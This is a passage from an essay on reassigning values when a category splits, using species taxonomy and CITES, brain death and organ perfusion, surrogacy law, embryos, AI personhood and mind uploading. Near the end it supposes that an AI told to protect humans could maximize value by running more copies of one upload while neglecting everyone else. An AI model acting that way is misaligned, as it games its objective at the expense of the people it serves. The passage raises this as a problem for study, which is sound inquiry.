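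The giraffe followed in August 2025, when the IUCN recognised the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes as separate species, according to Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species*. The evidence included DNA from giraffes in 21 countries and a study of skulls, according to Good Morning America's *4 giraffe species officially recognized*. The IUCN had rated the single species Vulnerable in 2016, and the four new species needed their own ratings. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* reports that the IUCN would next assess each one, and that early findings suggested three of the four might count as threatened.

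Splitting a species can change its conservation rating even if the number of animals stays the same. Some Red List criteria depend on population size, and a declining species can qualify as Vulnerable if it has fewer than 10,000 mature animals. According to 2025 estimates, about 7,000 of some 140,000 giraffes are northern giraffes. The northern giraffe can therefore meet a threshold that the combined species was far above. The split divides the population count among the new species, as pouring water into two cups divides its heat. A rate of decline is more like the water's temperature, which isn't divided between the cups.

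### Keeping protection when a name changes

Legal protection can depend on a species' name. CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, lists animals by scientific name. Its Appendix I rules out nearly all commercial trade, and Appendix II requires permits. When biologists split a species, one of the new species keeps the old name. *Loxodonta africana* used to cover all African elephants and now means only the savanna elephant. *Giraffa camelopardalis*, which CITES added to Appendix II in 2019, now means only the northern giraffe.

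An official who read the old list with the new meanings would stop protecting forest elephants and three of the four giraffe species, even though no government had voted for that. The same thing happens in feature absorption, where a general latent remains but no longer fires on some of its cases.

CITES guards against this by tying its lists to standard reference works, which the member countries adopt by vote. A new classification has no legal effect until they accept it, and in 2022 they still listed a single species of African elephant. Under the treaty's resolution on standard nomenclature, Conf. 12.11, scientific committees check whether a new classification would add species to the appendices or remove any. If it would, they recommend an amendment that keeps the original intent of the listing. In effect, each new species keeps the old protection until governments decide otherwise.

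Species that inherit protection when a species is split need not all be protected in the same way. CITES lists the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe in Appendix II and all other African elephants in Appendix I, though it divides them by country, not species. Some biologists want the law to follow the new classification more closely. *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances* urges international treaties to recognize four giraffe species, on the grounds that their lineages have been separate for hundreds of thousands of years.

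In November 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing the three northern subspecies of giraffe as endangered and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as threatened. It did not consider southern giraffes to be in danger, but it proposed treating them as threatened too, because inspectors would struggle to tell their hides and bones from those of the other kinds. Southern giraffes would therefore be protected for the sake of the other kinds, since traders could otherwise pass off parts of an endangered giraffe as parts of a southern one.

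## How were values reassigned when technology split death, parenthood and personhood?

Wildlife regulators can leave an old protection in place while they decide what each newly recognized species needs. Doctors and judges often have less time, because a patient is on a ventilator or a newborn needs a legal parent. Biologists discovered differences among giraffes that already existed, whereas ventilators and IVF separated properties that had always occurred together. People then had to decide which of those properties the old value belonged to.

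### Death

Once a doctor declares a person dead, treatment can stop, heirs inherit and an attacker may face a murder charge. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have died. Before ventilators, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function nearly always stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to decide which of them determined death.

American courts judged death by the heart and lungs. In a 1958 Arkansas Supreme Court case, a car crash had killed a man at once and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash, since neither regained consciousness. The court considered it settled that a person who is still breathing is not dead, so it dismissed the petition without hearing medical evidence.

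Ventilators had already begun to complicate the definition of death. The brain controls breathing, so before ventilators, a person whose whole brain had stopped working also stopped breathing. A ventilator can keep such a person's body supplied with oxygen, and the heart beating, typically for several days. French neurophysiologists described patients in this state in 1959 and called it *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma".

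Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) proposed that doctors declare these patients dead if they were completely unresponsive, had no reflexes and made no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to rule out low body temperature and sedating drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

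The committee openly stated two reasons for wanting a new criterion. Patients in irreversible coma burdened their families and hospitals short of beds, and the old criterion could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Both reasons concern the consequences of calling someone dead. The committee also told doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be disconnecting someone who was still alive under existing law.

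The report also made a factual argument. A stopped heart had been a good sign of death because the brain dies within minutes of the heart stopping, but machines could now keep the heart beating after the brain had died. De Georgia suggests in *History of brain death as death* that some of the later controversy may come from misunderstanding how the concept arose.

Kansas passed the first American law recognising brain-based death in 1970, and 27 states had one by 1981, but the laws differed. Connecticut's applied only to organ transplants. When doctors there found in 1981 that a patient named Melanie Bacchiochi had lost all brain function, they could have pronounced her dead that day if she had been an organ donor. She was not, so her physician was unwilling to turn off the ventilator.

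The President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981) uses her case to argue for one standard for every purpose. It considers three kinds of account of death. On whole-brain accounts, a person dies when the entire brain stops working, including the brainstem, which controls breathing. On higher-brain accounts, losing consciousness or whatever else is essential to being a person is enough. On other accounts, death is the end of the flow of blood and air, or the soul leaving the body.

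Patients like Karen Ann Quinlan, who was permanently unconscious but had a working brainstem, are alive on a whole-brain account of death and dead on a higher-brain account. Bernat, Culver and Gert, in *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, object that nobody can say exactly how much brain damage ends personhood, so the higher-brain account might come to count people with severe dementia as dead. They add that "died" means the same thing for a man as for a dog, though a dog was never a person. A defender of the higher-brain account could reply that the two deaths may be alike biologically and still matter for different reasons.

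The Commission recommended a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Quinlan was alive by this standard. All the states now recognise brain death in some form, though New Jersey has let families opt out on religious grounds since 1991. The brain standard applies to few deaths. In the Commission's survey of four hospitals, doctors could have used it before the heart stopped in only about 8% of deaths.

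Bernat and his co-authors thought the statute should have used the brain as its only standard and a stopped heart as a test for it. Being flattened by a steamroller is also a reliable sign of death, they wrote, but no one would put it in a definition. They also found the phrase about circulation ambiguous. If it means circulation without mechanical help, a man talking from an iron lung while wearing a pacemaker would count as dead. If it includes mechanical help, a body on a ventilator with no brain function would not count as dead by that standard. They complained that the Commission had never explained how its two standards were related.

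### The attempt to revise the statute

The accepted medical tests for brain death do not match the legal definition. The statute requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but according to The Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control the concentration of urine. To remove the mismatch, lawmakers could change the statute or doctors could change the tests.

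The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee in 2021 to revise the act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the questions the committee faced, including whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss is irreversible if nothing could reverse it. In this context, doctors call a loss permanent if it will not reverse on its own and nobody will try to reverse it. The commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft for discussion, set the old wording beside an alternative based on permanent loss and coma. A test for coma would not depend on the hypothalamus.

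The committee had invited more than 100 experts, and Scientific American reports wide support for some revision. But in the fall of 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely because it feared that views about death differed too much for the states to adopt any new version. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) describes the worry about a hodgepodge of state laws and reports that abolishing brain death, or requiring more tests, could greatly reduce the number of organ donors.

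Families have continued to challenge the standard in court. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*, reports that a two-year-old girl's parents sued a hospital to stop it from testing whether she was brain dead. Most such disputes begin after a diagnosis, but these parents wanted to prevent one because Texas law lets a hospital withdraw life support once doctors have declared a patient brain dead.

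### Restarting the circulation of a dead donor

The newest dispute is about donors whose hearts have stopped. A family decides to withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery, the heart stops, and doctors declare death a few minutes later. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons then attach a pump that restores blood flow to the organs to keep them from deteriorating. NRP is attractive because it could provide more organs in better condition when more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026).

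Critics say that NRP undoes the condition on which death was declared. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, told NPR that doctors can call someone dead by the circulatory standard only if they are not going to re-establish circulation, and NRP does re-establish it. In her view, the donors are no longer dead when surgeons take their organs. AOPO, the association of organ procurement organizations, answers in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that NRP begins only after the patient's own medical team, acting independently of the donation process, has determined death.

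That answer settles who declares death and when, but Ross asks whether the declaration remains true once blood is flowing again. As a precaution, the surgeons close off the vessels that supply the head, so the brain gets no blood even while the heart and kidneys do. This suggests a different defence, which is that restarting the rest of the circulation does not bring the patient back to life if brain function is what matters. But this defence applies the brain standard to a patient whom doctors declared dead by the circulatory standard, without the tests they would use for brain death, so it now matters how the two standards are related.

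It matters even more if the precautions fail. In November 2025 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, issued a safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols*. OPTN had received verified reports of blood returning to donors' brains, though such events were extremely rare. Possible causes included faulty clamps and unusual anatomy. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the government, told NPR that she and others had seen signs of life.

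OPTN's board approved the first national policy on NRP on November 6, 2026, to take effect on December 6. It requires surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past a clamp drains away. It also recommends against drugs that paralyse the donor, because they could hide movement. Morgan objects that most surgeons already clamp and cut. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency overseeing the system, says NRP is ethical and safe if surgeons do it properly.

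OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* describes a broad consensus that if signs of life appear, the team must stop and return the donor to the care of the original doctors. This treats the declaration of death as something doctors might have to take back. It also suggests that the people running the system would not regard a donor with a functioning brain as dead, even if the donor had been declared dead by the circulatory standard a few minutes earlier.

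Whether these changes followed the inheritance rule depends on which old concept counts as the parent. If it is "patient with a beating heart", patients without brain function should have kept all the protections of the living, as in Arkansas, but the model statute did the opposite. If it is "dead person", the statute followed the rule, because both kinds of death inherited every legal consequence of the old one. Mahtani's examples of the singing tenant and the two-sided coins raised the same difficulty for probabilities. Either way, the lawmakers rejected anything like an average. The Commission accepted that a special need might justify a separate status, but it did not want anyone to be dead for some purposes and alive for others.

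### Parenthood

For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child had also supplied the egg. IVF made it possible to put one woman's egg into another woman's womb, and surrogacy agreements added a third role, the woman who arranges the birth and means to raise the child. The law had attached a mother's rights and duties to the person who filled all three roles.

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court had to choose between a genetic mother and a birth mother. Crispina Calvert had no womb but could still produce eggs. She and her husband Mark created an embryo from her egg and his sperm, and Anna Johnson agreed to carry it for $10,000. Johnson's relationship with the couple broke down during the pregnancy, and both women claimed to be the mother. California law allowed a woman to prove motherhood either by having given birth or by genetic evidence, so each had valid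 proof.

A civil liberties group suggested that the court recognise both women as mothers. The majority declined, and ruled that when one woman gives birth to a child and another is its genetic mother, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth and raise the child as her own. The court reasoned that the child would not have existed without the Calverts' intention. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, and would have asked which arrangement was best for the child.

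In Britain, by contrast, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 makes the woman who carries a child its only legal mother, regardless of who supplied the egg. Intended parents can ask a court for a parental order that transfers legal parenthood to them, but the surrogate's consent counts only if she gives it at least six weeks after the birth. If this law had applied to Johnson and the Calverts, Johnson would have been the child's legal mother unless she agreed to a transfer.

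Neither choice follows from what "mother" used to mean, because every earlier birth fitted both, like the CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Somebody had to add the information needed to choose between them. California's judges used intention only to break a tie, so a woman who becomes pregnant by accident with her own egg is still the mother. The British rule is easier to apply at the moment of birth and protects a surrogate who changes her mind, but it leaves the intended parents without legal status for the child's first weeks.

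California later moved closer to inheritance. In 2005 its supreme court ruled that twins had two mothers, the woman who gave birth to them and her female partner, whose eggs were used. A 2013 law lets courts recognise more than two parents if recognising only two would harm the child. Each then has the full status of a parent.

Mitochondrial donation divides the mother's genetic role between two women. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes, and children inherit them almost entirely from the mother. If those genes carry a serious disease, doctors can fertilise the mother's egg and move its nuclear DNA into a donor's fertilised egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has nuclear DNA from its parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor. In July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported the first eight British babies born this way, to seven women.

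British regulations from 2015 do not treat a mitochondrial donor as a genetic parent. At 16, the children can ask for non-identifying information about her, whereas people conceived with donated eggs can generally learn the donor's identity at 18. The mitochondrial donor contributes very few genes compared with the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, but this supports the decision only if parenthood depends on how much a person contributed to a child's traits. A child who owes her health to the donor might still want to know the donor's name.

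### Embryos and embryo models

The law has generally treated a person as someone who has been born, and has given more limited protection to a fetus during pregnancy. Since the 1980s clinics have been able to freeze embryos and store them for years, so an embryo can exist without a pregnancy. The law could treat such an embryo as a child, wherever it is, or as the property of the people who made it. In a 1992 divorce case, the Tennessee Supreme Court rejected both views and placed frozen embryos in a category of their own, which deserves special respect because of their potential for human life.

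Alabama's highest court took the first view in February 2024. A hospital patient had wandered into a clinic's storage area in 2020, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a minor child. The court had already applied this law to a fetus in the womb, and now held that the law covers unborn children regardless of their location. The majority saw nothing in the text to justify an exception for embryos in a freezer. Justice Greg Cook dissented, arguing that nobody in 1872 could have understood "minor child" this way.

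The majority's reasoning is close to pure inheritance, since it gives the new kind of case the old protection unless the text contains a reason against it. IVF normally involves freezing embryos and discarding some, so several clinics stopped treatment for fear of lawsuits. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Alabama's legislature gave IVF providers immunity from civil suits and criminal prosecution for the death of or damage to embryos. The legislature did not decide whether a frozen embryo is a child, so it left the court's classification in place but removed most of its legal consequences.

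Embryo models resemble embryos, but researchers grow them from stem cells rather than from an egg and sperm. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported human models that looked much like an embryo 14 days after fertilisation. Britain and some other countries prohibit keeping real embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Scientists value the models partly because they can use them to study this stage without using embryos. However, the more closely a model resembles an embryo, the weaker the reasons for treating the two differently.

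Countries have classified embryo models differently. Australian law defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop to a certain stage, and in 2021 the regulator decided that this definition covered one type of model. British law predates such models, and most lawyers think it does not cover them. The Australian approach partly resembles de Blanc's translation method, which matches things by how they behave and ignores where they came from. It shares that method's weakness, because two structures can develop alike for two weeks and then differ in the respect that people care about, such as whether they could ever become a baby.

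In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to require review of all three-dimensional embryo models. The guidelines forbid transferring a model to a human or animal womb, or growing one towards the point where it could survive. The society set these limits without first deciding whether the models are embryos.

### Legal personhood for AI systems

Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, separated from being human long ago. A company can own property and go to court, although nobody thinks it can suffer. AI may also have separated conversation from experience. AI systems can hold a conversation as only people once could, but there is no agreement on whether they have experiences.

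In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Many experts objected that this would let manufacturers escape liability. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out personhood for AI, and Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The dispute continued in 2026.

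The two sides of the debate over AI personhood often argue about different things. The case for electronic persons was mainly about who should pay compensation, and it would apply to a machine with no inner life, just as it does to a company. Concern for an AI system's welfare would require evidence that it has experiences, which legislation cannot provide. Since legal rights and duties are separable, governments could give an AI system some of them without the rest.

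### How technology changes morality

Technology seems to have changed values in these cases, but philosophers disagree about how such changes happen. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) criticises what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which nearly everyone in a society replaces one set of values with another. He adds emergent change, in which people adopt new values for a new activity without giving up old ones, as teenagers on the early internet did when they came to prize open access. He also adds differential change, in which groups within a society change in different directions.

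Brain death fits the second of these patterns better than it fits the Simple Change Model. In the early 1980s, Bernat and his co-authors observed that most doctors had accepted the brain's central role in death, while most other people still thought of the heart and lungs. The dispute in Texas suggests that this difference persists. Parenthood also changed in different directions, but across legal systems rather than between doctors and the public. The rules for embryo models may be a case of emergent change, since they arose within a new field and replaced no earlier rules about such models.

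Nickel also rejects what he calls the Bypass Model, the view that outside forces can explain moral change without considering individual experience. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has defended a similar view. He grew up in Britain with racist and homophobic attitudes and cannot remember any moment when he lost them, so he attributes the change mainly to social structure. Nickel replies that new technology often leaves people unsure what they ought to do, and that this uncertainty helps explain why the outcome may be a stalemate or may differ arbitrarily between jurisdictions.

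Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel apply this idea to brain death, the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*. They argue that earlier theories do not fully explain why such technologies are disruptive, and that moral uncertainty supplies the missing part of the explanation. A doctor in 1965 could know everything about a ventilated patient's condition and still not know whether she had a duty to continue treatment. Nickel concedes that his categories need testing against historical cases.

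In 1967 Nicholas Rescher drew finer distinctions between the ways values change. These include redeploying a value (extending it to new things), rescaling it (changing its importance relative to other values) and restandardising it (changing how we judge whether something meets it). In these terms, Alabama's court redeployed the protection of children, and the Harvard committee restandardised death, if one accepts its view that the brain had mattered all along.

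### Did the concept of death change?

The President's Commission held that the concept of death had not changed. In its view, doctors had always treated the loss of heartbeat and breathing as signs that the organism as a whole had collapsed, not as death itself. Ventilators made those signs unreliable for some patients, so doctors needed other signs of the same event. On this account, nobody had to reassign any value, because the value had always been attached to that event.

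Bernat and his co-authors agree that technology did not change the concept of death, but they think it revealed that the concept had never been precise. They borrow an example from the philosopher William James. A hunter circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. The hunter has gone around the squirrel if that means passing to its north, west, south and east, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Before such a case came up, "go around" had no definite meaning to preserve. They think death differs from the squirrel case in one respect, since the end of the organism as a whole is much closer to what people had always meant by "death" than a stopped heart is.

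Other philosophers accept that equating brain death with death slightly redefines death, but argue that the change is legitimate. Lizza and colleagues go further, according to Bioethics Today's *The Grey Matters*. They hold that practical and moral considerations are inseparable from determining death, and that a person is dead after permanently losing the capacity to have interests, a capacity to which consciousness is central. They still require certainty that consciousness will not return, which doctors cannot have about patients in a vegetative state.

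The dispute over normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is evidence against the Commission's view that only the signs of death are in question. If that view were right, people who agreed about a donor's physical condition should agree about whether he was dead. Ross and Lynch both know that the pump restores blood flow to the heart and that surgeons try to keep blood from reaching the brain, but they still disagree about whether NRP is acceptable, and more measurements would not settle that disagreement. The Commission's view fits ordinary deaths better, because every definition gives the same answer in those cases.

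### Did values guide the split or follow it?

People recognised the new distinctions before they decided what to do about them. The French description of *coma dépassé* came eight years before the first human heart transplant and did not depend on demand for organs. Values had more influence on where lawmakers drew the line than on whether people recognised the distinctions. The Harvard committee cited the shortage of beds and the supply of organs in its opening paragraph, and California's judges could not have derived their preference for intended mothers from the biology of pregnancy.

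The need for organs influenced the definition of death, but so did the wish for a single standard that the public could accept. The Commission rejected a higher-brain standard as too radical a change, although that standard would have made many more patients available as donors. The drafters of the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* also advised states to keep the Act separate from their organ donation laws, because it should apply to every death.

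Values can also change a classification's effects after a court has made it. Alabama's Supreme Court presented its ruling that the loss of a frozen embryo counted as the death of a child as a reading of a statute. After clinics began suspending treatment, legislators who valued access to IVF acted to protect it, 19 days after the ruling.

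## What would happen to the value placed on humans if minds could be uploaded?

Uploading a mind would mean scanning a person's brain and running a computer program that works as the brain did. Nobody has done this to a human. If it became possible, it would separate properties that nearly always occur together in humans, much as ventilators allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. Anyone instructed to protect humans, including an AI system, would then have to decide which of those properties the instruction was about.

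A typical human is a living organism and also has a continuing psychology, meaning memories, beliefs and character that carry on from one day to the next. A human is a conscious subject, a single individual in one place, and a bearer of rights. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three procedures that would pull these apart. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a simulation. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed, so that the original and the upload both exist. The table assumes that in the first two procedures the body goes too:

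| | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | Copying, original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | Lost by degrees | Lost at once | Only the original |
| Continuing psychology | Kept | Kept, after a gap | Both |
| Conscious subject | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed for the copy |
| Single individual | Kept | Kept if only one copy runs | Lost |
| Bearer of rights | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided for the copy |

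### Would an upload be conscious?

According to biological theories of consciousness, only living things can be conscious, so an upload would experience nothing. According to functionalist theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious.

Chalmers favours functionalism and defends it with the gradual procedure. If each device does exactly what its neuron did, the person behaves as before and goes on reporting that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappears along the way, it either vanishes suddenly or fades. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to end it. If it fades, at some stage she will, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that she sees colours. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that she stays conscious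 throughout.

The argument assumes that a device can imitate a neuron perfectly, which would be false if neurons did something that no computer can calculate. It also relies on what seems plausible in a case nobody has observed. Observing one might not help, because the devices reproduce the person's behaviour, so she would report being conscious whether or not she was. Chalmers expects people to stop doubting once their own friends and relatives have had partial replacements. That may well happen, but their confidence would rest on the same reports.

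### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines having a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If Chalmers were killed, he would be dead even though the twin lived on, so two beings can have the same organisation without being the same person.

He gives one argument against surviving a destructive scan and one in favour. In the argument against, a nondestructive scan of a man called Dave leaves BioDave, who has the old brain, and DigiDave, the upload. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave when the old brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

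In the opposing argument, doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1% does not seem to turn him into someone else, so he is still Dave at the end. The doctors could do the same in hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit of this series is an instant replacement, which amounts to a destructive scan. Someone who denies that Dave survives such a scan can say that the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to when a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one instead of building a duplicate.

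Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one and would happily choose gradual replacement instead. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) argues that this preference is a mistake because the two procedures preserve identity equally well. But if they are equivalent, someone who is sure that scanning kills could conclude that gradual replacement also kills, only more slowly.

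Whether a person could survive being uploaded depends largely on what a person is. According to animalism, the best-known biological view, each of us is a human organism. This fits what we know from biology, and it means that nobody survives becoming a program. Brain transplants are a difficulty for animalism, because many people think that if surgeons moved your brain to another body and your mind went with it, you would wake up in the new body. Madden discusses another difficulty, conjoined twins, in *Personal Identity and the Self*. If two people can share one organism, we cannot count people by counting organisms.

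On psychological views, a person survives if the right kind of mental continuity continues, so an upload could be the same person. Robert Nozick proposed a compromise in 1981, the closest-continuer theory. It says that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, if that being is close enough and no other being is equally close. On this view, DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, but he would have been Dave if the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. Many philosophers dislike the implication that whether Dave survives as DigiDave can depend on what happens to a different body in another room.

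### Parfit's fission case

Derek Parfit considered a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both halves work well enough to preserve his memories and character in the two resulting people, A and B. If only A had woken up, we would say the man had survived as A, and the same goes for B. But A and B can live in different cities and think different thoughts, so they are two people. If the man were identical to both, A and B would be identical to each other. He therefore cannot be both, and neither has a better claim to be him.

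It seems to follow that the man no longer exists. Yet his connection to A is the same as if B had never woken up, and in that case he would have had everything he wanted from survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is Relation R, not identity. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) describes Relation R as psychological connectedness with the right kind of cause. A person can have this relation to any number of successors.

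If Parfit is right, Dave has no reason to fear a nondestructive scan, because he survives in the sense that matters as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply to his argument against destructive uploading, but he notes that it raises uncomfortable questions about the successors' rights. Both can be fully protected from torture, but they cannot both be the sole owner of Dave's house, and his wife may not want to be married to both. Someone who cares about such things has a reason to prefer a single successor, even if having two is otherwise no worse than ordinary survival.

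### What would count as human extinction?

If everyone on Earth chose to be uploaded and no living human bodies remained, would humanity have died out? Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that the answer depends on what we are. Animalists, who hold that we are biological organisms, would say that humanity was extinct, however content the uploads were. On a psychological view that allows minds to run on computers, humanity would have survived by moving to them.

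Sauchelli also considers a less extreme case, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. They may intend to return to biological bodies later. Sauchelli argues that an animalist would have to call this extinction too, because too little of the organism's internal organisation continues. He suspects that many researchers who worry about extinction would disagree. If so, they should not define humanity as a biological species.

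On the psychological view, if survival requires continuity of memory, an event that permanently cut everyone off from their memories would also threaten humanity's existence, even if it harmed nobody's body. Sauchelli does not choose between the two approaches. He doubts that present AI systems could count as some of us, because he is not convinced that a digital system can have our kind of consciousness.

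An instruction to prevent human extinction is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an instruction to protect humans, but a mistake would be harder to correct. If the animalists were right and everyone had uploaded destructively, no humans would be left to correct the mistake.

### What philosophers and other people think

More philosophers think uploading is death than think it is survival. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. About 1,000 answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5% accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 18.4% gave another answer. The question was optional for most participants, so those who answered it may not be typical even of the philosophers who took part.

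Opinion was more evenly divided on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. Doubts about machine consciousness may explain part of the difference, because the teletransporter rebuilds a biological brain. On whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards yes and 26.8% towards no. Views on the teletransporter also varied with people's theories of identity. In an earlier survey, from 2009, supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

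Experiments with the general public have mostly used duplicated bodies instead of computer programs. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, gave 100 American online workers a story about a man called Derek. In one version, a teletransporter sends him to two planets at once, where his wife hugs one arrival and his mother hugs the other. Of those who read this version, 70% said Derek hugged both women. The figure was 73% in a separate experiment whose story had surgeons put the halves of his brain into two new bodies. But when the researchers asked where the teletransported Derek was, only 56% ticked both planets.

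The result changes if the original is still there. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive and the text described the copy only from outside, 87% said that the original was them, 13% said both were, and nobody chose the copy alone. This supports the natural reaction to BioDave and DigiDave. Describing how it feels to wake up as the copy added nothing to the physical facts of the case, but it raised the share who chose the copy from 6% to 33%, averaged over versions in which the original lived and versions in which it died.

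De Freitas and Rips argue that people who answer "both" do not think of one person as two. When they asked another 269 people about a double teletransportation, 62% said that both arrivals were Derek, and 57% said that both could get into bed with his wife. Only 26% of a further group of 103 said they could imagine being two consciousnesses at once, which is fairly good evidence for this argument. The drop from 62% to 57% is weak evidence, because most people still said that both men could get into bed with Derek's wife.

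Woike and colleagues asked 704 people to divide $100,000 between two successors, each of whom would inherit some of their features. An equal split was the most common choice. Successors who inherited the participant's memories or personality got more money, but inheriting the body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. The participants' choices therefore fit the psychological view better than the biological one.

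Attitudes to uploading also depend on things that have little to do with identity. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* reports four studies with 952 participants. People who cared more about purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more inclined to condemn uploading, while people who were anxious about death or knew a lot of science fiction were more accepting.

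### One person becomes a thousand

Suppose an AI system is instructed to protect humans and gives each human a value of 1. A woman called Mara has her brain scanned, which destroys it, and a company runs 1,000 copies of the resulting program. The system now has to work out how much value there is to protect.

Under the inheritance rule, each copy is a kind of human and gets the value of 1 unless there is a reason against it, so the total is 1,000. A lack of consciousness could be such a reason if humans matter because they can suffer. But the system could instead have been valuing Mara's survival. If so, "Mara survives as 1,000 copies" inherits the value of "Mara survives", and the total is 1. Before uploading, the two readings always gave the same total, because each person who survived was exactly one human.

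The averaging condition gives no guidance if the system never expected uploads. They then made up none of the cases behind its value for "human", so they had no weight in the average and could have any value. Suppose instead that the system had expected the scan. It valued a successful scan at 1 and thought that the company would run a single copy with a probability of 90% and 1,000 copies with a probability of 10%. If a is the value of the first outcome and T the value of the second, then

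0.9a + 0.1T = 1

If a single upload is worth as much as a human, T is 1. If it is worth half as much, T is 5.5, and even if it is worth nothing, T is only 10. Counting every copy as a full human makes T 1,000 and the left side 100.9. To be consistent, the system would then have to either value a successful scan about a hundred times as highly as it did or stop counting every copy in full, and the condition does not determine which.

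A cautious system would consider several readings of its instruction. Suppose it considers three. If only organisms count, the 1,000 uploaded copies are worth 0. If the copies count together as one person, they are worth 1. If each copy counts separately, they are worth 1,000.

| Rule | Total value of the copies |
|---|---|
| Inheritance, each copy a human | 1,000 |
| Inheritance, Mara's survival | 1 |
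| Averaging, a single upload worth half a human | 5.5 |
| Caution, average of three equally likely readings | About 334 |
| Caution, worst case | 0 |

Caution would have been most useful before the scan. A nondestructive procedure would have left Mara alive, which is worth at least 1 under every reading, whereas the destructive one is worth 0 if only organisms count. Once the copies exist, it is less clear what caution requires. Suppose a fire breaks out and the system can save either the computer that runs the copies or Mara's brother. The worst case is 0 if it saves the computer and 1 if it saves the brother, so a system that compares worst cases saves him. But saving him could turn out to be 999 worse than saving the computer, while saving the computer could turn out to be at most 1 worse than saving him. A system that tries to limit its worst possible mistake therefore saves the computer.

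Inheritance also makes it possible to create value by copying people. If the system tried to maximize the number of protected humans, it could run more copies of Mara and neglect everyone else. An instruction to protect whoever already exists gives it no reason to make more copies, but the existing copies would still compete with other people for help. Voting raises a similar problem, since Mara's copies would have half the votes in a town with 1,000 other voters.

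Counting the copies as one person is most plausible at the start, when they are all alike. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Burning one copy of a novel does not destroy the novel, so on this view deleting one of Mara's copies would not destroy Mara. But a copy of a novel has no experiences to lose. If the uploads are conscious, deleting one after ten years would end a life that none of the others had lived, and counting them all as one person would leave out that loss.

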